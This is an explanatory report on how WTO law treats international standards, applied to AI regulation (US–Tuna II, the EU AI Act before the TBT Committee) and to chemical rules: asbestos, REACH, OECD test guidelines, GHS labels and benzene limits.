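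The panel accepted that the AIDCP definition was an international standard, but not that it would achieve the American objectives at the level of protection the United States had chosen. Both countries appealed. The appeal ruling, WTO's *United States* (2012), rejected Mexico's argument because the definition did not come from an "international standardizing body" and so was not an international standard.

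Such a body must have recognised activities in standardisation and be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because standardisation need not be the body's main work and a single standard can be enough. Participation by many countries is evidence of recognition, but recognition only by those who wrote the standard may not be enough, since the resulting obligations fall on all WTO members.

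The AIDCP failed the second condition. Countries whose ships had fished in the area while the agreement was open for signature could join, but others needed an invitation from the existing parties. Mexico called the invitation a formality, but the Appellate Body held that this would be true only if the invitation followed automatically once a country expressed interest, which Mexico had not shown. A body must also be open at every stage of a standard's development, so admitting everyone after the text is finished would not be enough.

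The United States still lost the case under Article 2.1, which forbids discrimination. Its labelling rules were strict about the fishing method Mexico used but more lenient about the harm that other methods did to dolphins elsewhere. A government that has no duty to use a standard therefore still may not discriminate against foreign products.

### The six principles of 2000

To interpret "open" and "recognised", the Appellate Body relied on six principles that the TBT Committee, on which all WTO members sit, had adopted in 2000. Locks summarises them along these lines:

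| Principle | What a standards body should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Make proposals and work programmes accessible and leave enough time for comments |
| Openness | Let all WTO members take part at every level of the work |
| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no country, region or supplier, and use consensus procedures |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulatory and market needs and to scientific developments, without harming competition or innovation |
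| Coherence | Avoid duplicating the work of other international bodies |
| Development dimension | Help developing countries take part and take account of their constraints |

The principles at first had little legal status, and the panel in EC–Sardines called them a "policy statement of preference". Ten years later the Appellate Body treated them as a subsequent agreement among WTO members about what the treaty means, because all members had adopted them by consensus. Their weight depends on how directly they bear on the words in dispute, and they are not a checklist that every standard must pass. But a standards body that follows them will find it easier to show that its work is recognised.

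The legal commentary *Tuna* (2012) points out that the ruling widens the range of bodies that can write international standards but also subjects them to closer scrutiny.

The Appellate Body also left undecided whether an international standard must be based on consensus, although it had ruled in EC–Sardines that this was unnecessary. A country challenging a standard that passed by a narrow vote could now cite the third principle. EC–Sardines remains the clearer authority, but the country's argument would be stronger than it was in 2002.

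### What this means for a standard written by a closed club

Suppose ten governments with large AI industries write a safety standard together and admit other countries only by unanimous invitation. After US–Tuna II, their standard would not count as an international standard under the TBT Agreement, however good it was. Other countries would have no duty to use it. The ten could still write it into their own laws, but they would get no presumption under Article 2.5 and would have to defend those laws on their merits.

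The 38 mostly wealthy members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) decide together which countries may join, so under the tuna test a country that ignored the OECD's definition of an AI system would probably not violate Article 2.4, even though that definition has spread into national laws. CEN and CENELEC, which are writing the European standards for the AI Act, are regional bodies under the TBT Agreement. Their standards do not count as international unless they adopt the text of an international standard.

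A consortium of five AI developers would also have trouble showing that it is impartial. The Appellate Body held that a standards body must not privilege particular interests, and the third principle warns against favouring particular suppliers. The United States has long argued that organisations such as IEEE and ASTM, which individuals and companies join directly, can write international standards if they follow the six principles. That argument depends on these organisations being open to participants from any country.

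ISO and IEC would very likely pass the test of open membership, even though Azevedo notes that few experts from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia work in SC 42, their joint AI subcommittee. The Appellate Body said that membership rules count against a body if they disadvantage some countries in practice, but no membership rule keeps out a country that stays away because it cannot spare the engineers.

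A closed club can gain legal standing by submitting its text to ISO and IEC, which have a procedure for adopting outside specifications. The text must then pass a vote of national bodies, including those of countries the club left out. If the founders kept the group small so they could agree on something strict, they may lose that strictness in the vote.

### Enforcement without a functioning Appellate Body

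Three members of the Appellate Body hear each appeal. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the number of members fell below three. The last one left in November 2020. Panels still hear cases, but a losing government can now file an appeal that nobody can hear. The panel's report then never becomes binding, and the WTO cannot authorise retaliation of the kind that the United States and Canada used in the hormone dispute.

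Some WTO rulings can still be enforced. A losing government may decide not to appeal, as happened in 2024 after a panel ruled on Malaysia's complaint about EU restrictions on palm oil in biofuels. Some members, including the EU, China, Canada, Japan and Brazil, have also agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration, so China could get a binding ruling against an EU law on AI. The United States has not joined this group, so a case between it and the EU could end with an appeal that nobody hears. The EU adopted a law in 2021 that lets it impose trade penalties on countries that block a ruling with such an appeal.

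Most disagreements never reach a panel. Governments must notify the TBT Committee of draft regulations that could significantly affect trade and do not follow an international standard. Other members can comment and, if dissatisfied, raise a *specific trade concern* in the committee. According to Azevedo, members had submitted 54,643 notifications and raised 835 concerns under the TBT Agreement by July 2024, compared with only 11 disputes. Notifications can prompt a government to change a rule before it takes effect, when changes are easiest.

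The committee cannot order anyone to do anything. Azevedo reviewed its minutes on AI and found the discussions superficial. Governments that settle a concern between themselves do not have to publish what they agreed. She points to a more structured procedure under the SPS Agreement, which sets deadlines, has a facilitator oversee the talks and ends with a final report.

### Is an AI model a product?

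The TBT Agreement covers only goods. The ISO/IEC guide from which it takes its vocabulary also covers services, but the negotiators excluded them. Services fall under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS).

A surgical robot or a talking doll is a product even if an AI model controls it. A chatbot that people use over the internet looks more like a service. In a 2009 dispute over Chinese restrictions on foreign media, the Appellate Body held that China's commitments on services covered the electronic distribution of music. A model that customers download and run on their own computers is harder to classify because it resembles both packaged software and an electronic transmission. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (Benifei, 2026), a discussion paper for a conference of parliamentarians, describes AI as affecting goods, services and data flows at once.

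The classification matters because GATS has no equivalent of Article 2.4. When judges examine a country's technical standards for services, they must take account of international standards that the country applies. This duty covers only the sectors that the country has agreed to open. A government that regulates a cloud-based model is therefore much freer to ignore an ISO standard than a government that regulates a talking doll.

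Even a rule about a product falls under Article 2.4 only if it is a technical regulation. WTO judges ask whether it applies to an identifiable product, lays down characteristics of that product and is mandatory. Production methods can count if they are related to the product's characteristics. In a dispute over seal products, the Appellate Body required a sufficient connection between the two but declined to say exactly what would be sufficient.

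Many AI rules lie close to that line. A maximum error rate for a diagnostic device describes the device, but a duty to keep records of how a company trained the model may not. Azevedo asks whether the AI Act's requirements for a "safe" system are characteristics of a product, and leaves the question open. A standard for how a company organises its risk management may also specify too little about any product to count under the TBT Agreement.

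### AI rules before the TBT Committee

By July 2024, governments had already notified the WTO of around 500 measures on digital products, including drones, connected devices, medical software and AI, and 51 of these had led to trade concerns. On the notification form, governments identify the products a measure covers as best they can. The EU listed its AI Act under information technology, while Kenya filed a code of practice for AI applications under the customs heading for electrical machinery.

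The EU notified the WTO of its draft AI Act in November 2021, describing the rules as covering AI systems whether or not they are built into physical products. China raised a concern in March 2022, arguing that the definition of an AI system was too broad and that authorities should not be able to demand source code. The EU replied that its definition built on the OECD's and had to be broad enough to cover later technology. It said authorities could request source code only when they needed it to check a high-risk system, and would have to give reasons. China returned to the subject in November 2022 and again in 2023, this time questioning the conformity assessment procedures and the size of the fines. The EU answered that it had modelled the fines on those in its data protection law.

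Related rules on cybersecurity have caused more friction. Locks counted about 80 notifications of such rules by mid-2023, nearly two thirds of them since 2020. Other members complained about requirements for internet-connected products, limits on equipment from high-risk 5G suppliers and duties to store data locally. Some objected that the measures departed from international standards.

The committee discussed AI standards in November 2025, at a session that also covered semiconductors and satellite positioning. Speakers said that standards needed to keep up with the technology and that more developing countries should help write them, according to the WTO's *Los Miembros examinan normas sobre tecnología, abordan 70 preocupaciones comerciales*. Several governments said they already consult international standards when they draft rules for these technologies. The committee adopted no rules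 on AI itself at that meeting, but it did adopt guidance on how governments should report later changes to a measure they have notified, which is useful for AI laws that legislators keep amending. By May 2026, members had still not agreed on new chairs for the TBT Committee and 14 other WTO bodies, as Freight News reported in *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at Goods Council meeting* (2026).

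### Could an international standard hold back a stricter AI law?

WTO law could arguably give a voluntary AI standard legal weight. ISO and IEC are open to all countries, so a standard from SC 42 would probably qualify as international. Governments would then have to use all its relevant parts in their rules for AI products, not just the ones they liked. The duty starts when a standard is nearly finished, and EC–Sardines suggests that it also applies to laws already in force. Since ISO standards need broad support, the text may well be weaker than what the most cautious government wants. That government would then have to defend every extra requirement against exporters who comply with the standard. Some trade lawyers focus more on the benefits of common rules. Azevedo (2025), for example, examines how the TBT Agreement could reduce the fragmentation of AI regulation.

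Governments have a stronger case for adding requirements to a standard when those requirements concern safety. For example, a standard might require makers of talking dolls to assess whether a doll could give children dangerous advice, but set no limit on how often this may happen. A country that banned dolls giving such advice in more than one in a thousand test conversations would be adding to the standard, and might not be contradicting it. The conflict would be clearer if the standard expressly let manufacturers choose the acceptable rate. But the complaining country would still have to show that the manufacturers' own limits achieve the level of safety the regulator has chosen, which would be very hard if some manufacturers accept a rate of one in ten.

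Under Article 2.2, the complainant could also propose a less restrictive rule that protects children equally well. A test that only domestic companies could realistically pass would invite a claim of discrimination. But unlike the SPS Agreement, which was applied in EC–Hormones, the TBT Agreement does not make a formal risk assessment a separate condition for regulating.

International standards are more likely to constrain governments on definitions, labels and test methods. A country that invents its own test for the doll, when an international test measures the same thing just as well, will struggle to explain why the international one is inappropriate. The presumption in Article 2.5 is less useful for AI laws than for ordinary product safety rules. The EU's notification listed consumer protection and human safety among the AI Act's objectives, and these fit Article 2.2. But the Act also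 protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, which Article 2.2 does not list. The EU may pursue them as legitimate objectives, but it could not rely on the presumption for the parts of the Act that serve them, even if those parts copied an ISO standard word for word.

Governments feel much of the pressure to follow a standard before anyone brings a case. A ministry with two trade lawyers may copy an ISO text because that takes little work and is defensible, even if a stricter rule would probably survive a challenge. Many smaller countries lack the resources the EU has to argue with China for two years over a definition.

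## Asbestos and REACH: national chemical rules stricter than the international norm

In December 1996 France banned asbestos, a group of fibrous minerals that builders had used for decades in pipes, roofing and insulation. Canada exported chrysotile, or white asbestos, which by then made up nearly all the asbestos in use. Canada argued at the WTO that France should have followed international texts on how to use chrysotile safely. The case, EC–Asbestos, was formally against the EU, which represents France at the WTO.

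The French decree banned making, importing or selling asbestos fibres or products containing them. It allowed temporary exceptions for chrysotile products that had no safer substitute, and ministers had to review the list of exceptions every year. France had already banned the amphiboles, the other main family of asbestos, in 1994.

### What "controlled use" required

According to the WTO panel's record of the arguments, Canada said that amphiboles had caused most of the disease. Amphibole fibres can stay in the lungs for decades, while chrysotile fibres may break down within months, and modern products bind them in cement. Canada therefore favoured "controlled use", under which workers keep dust levels down and governments ban only those uses where this is impossible. It relied mainly on four texts:

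| Text | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| ILO Convention 162 (1986) | Laws to control workers' exposure; a ban on crocidolite (an amphibole) and on spraying asbestos; replacement or prohibition in other cases where workers' health requires it and this is practicable |
| ILO Recommendation 172 (1986) | Use of asbestos only where the risks can be prevented or controlled; checks on the safety of substitutes |
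| ILO Code of Practice (1984) | Dust control in mining, manufacturing, construction and demolition |
| ISO 7337 (1984) | Precautions for cutting asbestos cement on building sites, such as wetting it and using low-speed saws |

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate workplace rules. Only ISO 7337 came from a standards body. According to a critical account published by the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group, ISO could not cite any exposure measurements to support its advice that workers could use certain saws and lathes without dust extraction. The account also suggests that the asbestos industry may have written the standard, but ISO did not disclose who did.

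None of the four texts limited how much asbestos a product could contain. Canada did cite a limit for workplace air, from a 1989 World Health Organization expert meeting. The experts recommended at most 2 fibres per millilitre, averaged over eight hours, and hoped governments would lower this to 1. France's limit just before the ban was 0.1 fibres per millilitre.

The EU replied that these texts were not standards under the TBT Agreement because they did not specify product characteristics. It added that France had used them as a basis anyway, since Convention 162 lists "total or partial prohibition" among the measures a government may take. But the convention refers to prohibition "in certain work processes", and France had banned asbestos almost entirely, which weakens the second argument.

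### How the WTO ruled on the health risk

The WTO panel consulted four scientists, who all considered chrysotile cement a danger to health. They knew of no level of exposure below which the risk of cancer disappears. The panel accepted in 2000 that controlled use might work in mines and factories, but it was much more doubtful about building sites, where workers move around and often lack training, and about people who do their own repairs. Asbestos cement stays in a building for decades, and nobody can guarantee that a person who drills into it will take precautions.

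The panel also found that the international texts offered less protection than France's rules, including those in force before the ban. To keep exposure down to 0.1 fibres, a workplace would have to go beyond the international standards, for instance by containing the product completely, and few industries could do this. One of the scientists said that even then a significant risk would remain.

The panel applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's basic treaty on goods. Under GATT, a government may not treat imports worse than "like" domestic products, but it may take measures "necessary" to protect human life or health. The panel decided that chrysotile was like the substitute fibres France still allowed, so the ban broke the rule on equal treatment. It then found that the health exception justified the ban.

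In March 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body went further in France's favour. It held that the panel should have considered cancer risk when comparing the fibres, and that Canada had failed to prove they were alike. The ban therefore did not break the rule against discrimination. It also agreed that the health exception would have covered the ban.

A measure is necessary under the exception if the government could not reasonably have used a less restrictive one to achieve the same goal. The Appellate Body left the choice of goal to France, which wanted to halt the spread of asbestos-related health risks. Controlled use would have let some of the risk continue, so it was not a real alternative. Under this reasoning, a lot depends on how a government describes its goal. If France had said it wanted to reduce the risk by 90%, the judges would have had to examine whether better precautions could achieve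 that.

The Appellate Body also held that a government need not quantify the risk and may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from a respected source. France did not need to rely on a minority opinion, because international agencies had recognised since 1977 that chrysotile causes cancer. This part of the ruling would matter more for a hazard on which scientists are still divided.

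France defended its asbestos ban more easily before the WTO than the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defended its own in an American court. The EPA tried to phase out most uses of asbestos in 1989, but the court annulled the ban two years later. As Canada told the WTO panel, the court wanted the agency to prove that the banned products posed an unacceptable risk.

### What the judges left open

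The panel had thought that the TBT Agreement did not apply to the ban. The Appellate Body disagreed, because a rule that every product must be free of asbestos lays down a product characteristic. But it declined to rule on Canada's claims under the agreement, including that France had a duty to use international standards, because the panel had made no findings on these claims and no WTO judge had interpreted the provisions.

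The judges therefore never decided whether an ILO convention or ISO 7337 counted as a relevant international standard, or whether France had ignored them unlawfully. Canada would probably have lost on this too, because under the approach the Appellate Body took in EC–Sardines the following year, it would have had to prove that controlled use could achieve France's goal, and the panel had already found that it could not.

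Canada also argued that it deserved a remedy for lost trade even if the ban was lawful. The panel found that Canada had not proved its case, but the Appellate Body confirmed that a government can face such a claim even over a lawful health measure.

### Chrysotile in the Rotterdam Convention

France could ban chrysotile, but governments have not agreed even on a duty to warn importing countries about it. The Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004, lists hazardous chemicals subject to *prior informed consent*. Each country states whether it will accept imports of a listed chemical, and exporting countries must make sure their companies follow that decision. Listing does not ban a chemical, and it mostly helps countries that cannot easily investigate the chemical themselves.

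A scientific committee recommends chemicals for the list after at least two countries from different regions have banned or severely restricted them. The parties then decide by consensus, and a single government can block a listing, which makes the rule stricter than ISO's. The parties agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met the criteria, but they have not listed it at any of the ten conferences from 2006 through 2025.

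In 2006, when the chrysotile trade was worth about $600 million a year, the objectors included Canada, Ukraine, Russia, Kyrgyzstan, India, Iran and Peru. Insurance Journal (2011) named Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam. Canada dropped its opposition in 2012 and banned asbestos in 2018, but the deadlock continued. The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* reported that campaigners accused seven countries, including Russia and Zimbabwe, of blocking the listing after Canada had dropped out. *UN Convention Defiled*, by the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen, lists the objectors in 2023 as Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan.

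According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), six parties opposed listing chrysotile in May 2025, and the conference postponed the question to its next meeting. The conference listed two pesticides but failed to agree on eight other entries, including chrysotile and mercury. Kazakhstan proposed dropping any item left unresolved after three meetings, which could have permanently removed chrysotile from the agenda, but withdrew the proposal after a debate.

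### Attempts to allow voting

In 2017, supporters of listing proposed changing the rules so that three quarters of the parties could list a chemical. The union magazine Hazards blamed governments that supported the asbestos industry for defeating the plan. The same conference also failed to list chrysotile. Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances* quotes a public health researcher who called that failure "the tyranny of the minority".

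Six years later, fourteen countries proposed a way around the consensus rule, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) reported during the talks. They wanted a second list for chemicals on which the parties could not agree. Joining it would have been optional, and the countries that joined could have added chemicals by a three-quarters vote. A government that sold or used chrysotile could have stayed out.

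Creating the second list meant amending the convention, which itself required three quarters of the votes. Nigeria called for a vote, and Russia appealed twice against holding one. Each appeal led to a secret ballot and more hours of delay. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life*, 92 of the 132 parties voting (70%) supported the proposal, seven votes short. The same share would have been enough to adopt a standard at Codex. In 2025 the parties again put off a decision on the convention's general voting rules.

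The objectors have kept chrysotile off the list, but more than 60 countries have banned it anyway. The deadlock mostly harms people in countries that still import asbestos and whose governments would have benefited from the warning.

### REACH before the TBT Committee

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the EU's main law on chemicals and covers far more products than any asbestos ban. Before the EU adopted it in 2006, companies could sell most older chemicals without providing much safety data, and regulators had to find evidence of harm before they could act. Under REACH, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. Larger quantities require more data. A company that does not register a substance the law covers may not sell it in the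 EU.

For most chemicals, REACH requires companies to provide information and manage risks, but it does not set a safety limit. The EU can restrict substances that pose an unacceptable risk, and companies need permission to use some of the most hazardous ones.

More than 30 WTO members raised concerns about REACH in the TBT Committee, starting in 2003, when it was still a draft, and continuing for more than a decade. They mainly argued that the law restricted trade more than necessary, because companies had to pay for data even on substances that nobody suspected of being harmful. Developing countries worried that their smaller exporters could not afford this. Foreign manufacturers also disliked having to register through their importers or a representative in the EU.

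Some complaints about REACH were highly technical. REACH exempts polymers, the long molecules that plastics are made of, from registration, but importers have to register the smaller molecules used to make them. A European polymer maker can often rely on its supplier's registration, while an importer may have to trace the ingredients through several foreign companies. Businesses challenged this rule in the EU courts and lost in 2009. IISD, a research institute, reported that three of the 48 concerns at the TBT Committee's meeting in June that year were about EU chemicals policy. The United States questioned REACH's accreditation requirements, and Japan asked about restrictions on particular substances.

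### What the EU changed

The EU made its largest concessions before the law was final. After a public consultation in 2003, the European Commission exempted polymers from registration and reduced the data required for substances sold in small quantities. The final law also exempts chemically unmodified ores, which was important to mining countries. Later the EU cut registration fees for small companies and set rules for sharing the cost of data between companies.

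It is hard to tell how much of this was due to pressure at the WTO, because European chemical companies wanted many of the same changes. In 2003 the leaders of Britain, France and Germany jointly urged the Commission to protect the industry's competitiveness. The EU kept the central requirement that companies must supply data if they want to sell.

No country brought a formal dispute over REACH, but few trade concerns lead to one, so this is weak evidence that the law complied with WTO rules. The timing of the complaints was also normal. *The role of WTO committees through the lens of specific trade concerns*, a study of 555 concerns raised between 1995 and 2018, found that governments mostly target drafts when they challenge a measure's compliance with the TBT Agreement.

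A complainant would also have had a difficult case. REACH applies to European and foreign companies alike, so discrimination would have been hard to prove except on details such as the polymer rule. There were international guidelines for testing chemicals, but no international standard on which chemicals needed data before they could be sold. The complainant would therefore have had to argue mainly that a less restrictive law could protect health and the environment equally well. After EC–Asbestos, governments had reason to doubt that this argument would succeed. The large exporters also had less to gain from a case once they had paid for their registrations, which were due in 2010 for the chemicals sold in the largest quantities.

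### Did other countries copy REACH?

South Korea is the best example. In 2013 it passed a similar law, K-REACH, which at first required companies to register 510 existing chemicals. A later amendment extended this to all existing chemicals sold in quantities of at least a tonne a year. But South Korea also had its own reasons to act. In 2011 investigators linked a series of fatal lung injuries to disinfectants that people put in their humidifiers.

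Türkiye adopted its own version of REACH in 2017, and the United Kingdom kept REACH as domestic law after leaving the EU. These cases are weaker evidence of the law's appeal, because Türkiye has a customs union with the EU and the UK already had REACH. China strengthened its registration rules in 2010, but only for new chemicals. The United States reformed its chemicals law in 2016 but did not adopt a general duty to register existing chemicals with a full set of safety data. It relies more on the EPA to select and evaluate chemicals.

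### Legal protection or market size?

One explanation for these outcomes is that trade law leaves room for serious health measures. The trade law specialists Howse and Tuerk point out that the original GATT mainly prevented governments from discriminating against imports. EC–Asbestos fits this explanation well, since France won with strong evidence and a ban that applied equally to everyone. The EU lost the dispute over its hormone ban, which had much weaker support.

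But the EU kept the hormone ban because it could afford the tariffs that the United States and Canada put on its exports. This supports the other explanation, that the EU keeps its rules because its market is large. Market size also better explains why foreign companies complied with REACH while their governments were still complaining about it, since a chemical company that refused to register would have lost hundreds of millions of customers.

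Smaller countries are a better test, since they have the same legal rights but much less economic power. Chile banned asbestos in 2001 and kept its ban, so a large market is not essential. But Sri Lanka postponed its planned asbestos restrictions after Russia, the world's largest asbestos producer, suspended imports of Sri Lankan tea in December 2017, officially because of a beetle found in a shipment. Russia soon lifted the suspension.

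EC–Asbestos would have given Sri Lanka a good defence if Russia had challenged its restrictions at the WTO. It was little help against losing a major tea market, because a WTO case takes years and tea growers needed to sell their harvest. The legal explanation therefore accounts well for France's win, but market size matters more for whether a government can withstand pressure outside litigation.

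## Chemical tests and hazard labels: agreement on measurement without agreement on limits

The EU and the United States regulate chemicals very differently, but a company that has properly tested a pesticide on rats in Ohio does not have to repeat the study for European regulators. Governments agreed to this through the OECD, which standardises how laboratories test chemicals. A separate UN system, the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), standardises how to turn test results into warning labels. Neither system limits how much of a chemical people may be exposed to.

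### Mutual Acceptance of Data

The OECD's 1981 *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (MAD) requires each member country to accept safety data from the others if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). The decision is legally binding, but the OECD has no court to enforce it.

Each government still decides which tests to require and how to interpret the results. If France requires a test on earthworms and Japan does not, the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system does not oblige Japan to require it too. The two countries also don't have to agree on what earthworm death rate is acceptable.

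An OECD Test Guideline is a test method standard that specifies which animals or cells to use, how to dose them and what to measure. The OECD has more than 160 of them.

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) covers how the laboratory is run. It began in the 1970s as a response to fraudulent data, according to *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* (Jacobs, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024). A study director signs the plan before the experiment begins and takes responsibility for the final report. Staff who do not work on the study check that it follows the rules. Anyone who corrects a measurement must leave the original readable and note the date and reason. The laboratory archives the raw data so that inspectors can reconstruct what happened.

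Other countries are obliged to accept a study only if a national programme has inspected the laboratory and the OECD has evaluated that programme. Not every OECD member has passed this evaluation. The obligation also applies only to the types of product that a country's inspectors cover, so other governments may refuse cosmetics data from a country whose inspectors do not cover cosmetics.

Since 1997, countries outside the OECD have been able to join its system for mutual acceptance of chemical safety data in two stages. A provisional member must accept data from the others, but they do not yet have to accept its data. Three experts then visit to evaluate its inspection programme. If they find it satisfactory, the OECD can invite the country to become a full adherent, with the same rights as OECD members. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have become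 full adherents, which with the 38 OECD members makes 45 countries. China, the world's largest chemical producer, is not a full adherent.

### What the system saves

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimated that its chemical safety work saves governments and industry a net €309 million a year. About two thirds of the gross savings come from pesticides. On average, companies introduced 11 new pesticides a year, spent €21.5 million testing each one and sold it in 3.5 regions of the world. With MAD, they pay for the tests once, which costs €236.5 million. Without it, the OECD assumed, regulators in the other 2.5 regions would reject 35% of the data and companies would have to repeat those tests:

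€236.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207 million

The 35% is the weakest part of the calculation, because it comes from surveys of the companies that benefit. The OECD considers it conservative, since regulators would probably reject more data from unfamiliar methods. If they rejected only 10%, the saving on pesticides would be €59 million, still seven times the programme's yearly cost, which the OECD put at €8.4 million. That cost includes the OECD's staff and the delegates' time and travel, but not the laboratory work needed to validate new tests. The estimate of savings also leaves out medicines, where the savings may be large.

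Companies therefore gain a lot from MAD, and governments give up little control over safety decisions. This probably explains much of its success.

### How a test becomes a guideline

Only a member country, the European Commission or OECD staff can propose a guideline, according to *Scientific concepts and methods for moving persistence assessments into the 21st century*. National coordinators, who are officials from national regulators, decide once a year which proposals to take up. The OECD's *National co-ordinators of the Test Guidelines programme* says industry, environmental and animal protection groups also contribute expertise.

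Scientists then have to validate the test by checking whether it gives the same result when repeated and whether that result is useful for judging harm to people or wildlife. The main tool is a *ring trial*, in which usually at least three laboratories run the same protocol, preferably on coded samples so that the laboratories don't know which chemical is which. After an independent peer review, the national coordinators adopt the guideline by consensus.

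The Hershberger test, for example, screens for *endocrine disruptors*, chemicals that interfere with hormones, by looking for effects on androgens such as testosterone. Castrated male rats produce very little testosterone, so the glands and muscles that depend on it stop growing. Researchers give the rats a chemical for ten days and then weigh five of these tissues. If the tissues have grown, the chemical acts like an androgen. To find chemicals that block androgens, they also give the rats testosterone and see whether the chemical reduces its effect.

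Scientists had used versions of the Hershberger bioassay for more than 70 years, but they had no internationally agreed protocol and disagreed about which tissues to weigh. The OECD began its work on endocrine disruptors in 1997. *The OECD Program to Validate the Rat Hershberger Bioassay to Screen Compounds* (Owens, Zeiger and colleagues, 2006) describes the first phase of validation, in which 17 laboratories tested a strong androgen and a strong androgen blocker in 2000 and 2001. One laboratory gave its doses in micrograms instead of milligrams and saw no effect. Four others removed only one of two muscles they were supposed to weigh together. The organisers found that castrating the rats too early made one of the tissues hard to dissect, so they changed the protocol.

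The second phase used weaker chemicals. Owens, Gray and colleagues (2007) report that 40 of 41 studies detected an effect. The exception was a study of the weakest blocker, by a laboratory whose measurements varied a lot. The laboratories volunteered and paid their own costs, and some started about a year after others because of budget concerns. The programme then needed a third phase with coded samples, including inactive chemicals, to check that the test did not produce false positives.

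The OECD adopted the *Hershberger Bioassay in Rats* as a guideline in September 2009, about 12 years after the work began. A version using young uncastrated rats, which would have spared the animals surgery, missed some weak androgen blockers. The OECD published it only as guidance, which the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system does not cover.

### Is validation too slow?

*Scientific concepts and methods* says that developing a guideline often takes more than ten years and that adoption alone takes at least two, so the science in a new guideline may already be a decade old. In *Regulatory Testing for Endocrine Disruptors; Need for Validated Methods and Integrated Approaches*, Grignard, de Jesus and Hubert (2022) point out that the validated tests cover only a few hormonal pathways. All three researchers work for PEPPER, a French public-private platform that helps developers prepare tests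 for validation.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for a British health agency and for companies such as BASF and Dow, disagree with critics who want to make ring trials optional. Jacobs and colleagues give examples of tests that looked promising until other laboratories tried them. In a trial of one test for oestrogen-like chemicals, laboratories reproduced one another's results in only 14 of 26 cases, and the developers abandoned the test. They also say that delays often start because developers submit a test before it is ready.

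The paper's own examples suggest that paperwork and negotiation also slow adoption. The ring trial for KeratinoSens, a cell test for skin allergies, took less than a year and ended in early 2010, but the OECD did not adopt the test until 2015. Experiments on a fish gill cell test took less than two years, and adoption took another five. Cutting the ring trials would have saved little time in either case and removed the best evidence that the tests work. The OECD is revising its validation guidance to clarify when a test is ready and expects to finish in 2027, according to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* (2026), a conference programme from a European toxicology society.

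### How the GHS turns results into labels

Before the GHS, the same test result could lead to very different labels. A chemical that killed half the rats given an oral dose of 257 milligrams per kilogram of body weight was "toxic" in the United States, "harmful" in the EU and non-toxic in India. Governments called for a common system at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and the UN published the first edition of the GHS in 2003. The OECD worked out the criteria for health and environmental hazards.

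The GHS has about 30 hazard classes, such as flammable liquids, skin irritation, cancer and harm to aquatic life. Most are divided into categories by severity. For chemicals that are poisonous when swallowed, the categories depend on the LD50, the dose that kills half the test animals:

| Category | LD50 (mg per kg of body weight) | Signal word | Warning on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
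| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

The chemical with an LD50 of 257 falls into category 3. The label also carries a symbol, in this case a skull and crossbones.

Mixtures such as paints and cleaning products have their own cut-off values. For example, a product that contains at least 0.1% of a known human carcinogen counts as a carcinogen itself. These values determine only the label, so a shop can sell a product marked "Fatal if swallowed" unless another law prohibits it.

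### The building-block rule

The GHS is not a treaty and has no force until a government writes it into law. Governments may choose which hazard classes and categories to adopt, but they should use the GHS criteria and label for each one they adopt. This made the system easier to accept, because a country could join without regulating hazards it had never regulated before.

It also means that labels still differ. Neither the EU nor the American workplace rules use category 5 for swallowed poisons, so a chemical with an LD50 of 3,000 needs no such warning there but may need one elsewhere. The American rules cover liquids that catch fire only at fairly high temperatures (a flash point between 60 and 93°C), but the EU rules do not. The American rules omit environmental hazards because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which wrote them, regulates only worker safety. American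 pesticide labels follow an older scheme, under which the chemical with an LD50 of 257 is labeled "Warning" instead of "Danger".

Some differences come from choices the GHS itself allows. It offers two cut-offs for suspected carcinogens in mixtures, 0.1% and 1%. American workplace rules use the lower one and EU rules use the higher, so a solvent containing 0.5% of a suspected carcinogen is classified as hazardous in American workplaces but not in the EU. American manufacturers may still leave the warning off the label at that concentration.

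In 2023 the EU also created a hazard class for endocrine disruptors, which the GHS does not have. The OECD published a report in 2025 on the science of identifying such chemicals under the GHS, according to *Experiences from the OECD with Hazard Assessment and Its Tools*, a presentation by an OECD official (Carregal Romero, 2025).

Governments had hoped to have the GHS fully working worldwide by 2008. Ten years later, the UN Environment Programme found that more than 120 countries had not implemented it. The EU, the United States, China and Japan were among those that had, so the system covered most of the chemical trade. The countries without it were mainly poorer ones, where workers often have the least protection from hazardous chemicals.

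### Benzene: the same hazard, different limits

Benzene, which is found in petrol and used to make plastics, causes leukaemia. It belongs in the GHS's highest category for carcinogens in both the EU and the United States. The most important evidence comes from studies of factory workers, which MAD does not cover, but regulators on both sides accept that these studies show benzene causes cancer in people.

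American employers must keep benzene in workplace air to an average of no more than 1 part per million (ppm) over eight hours. The EU's limit has been 0.2 ppm since April 2026.

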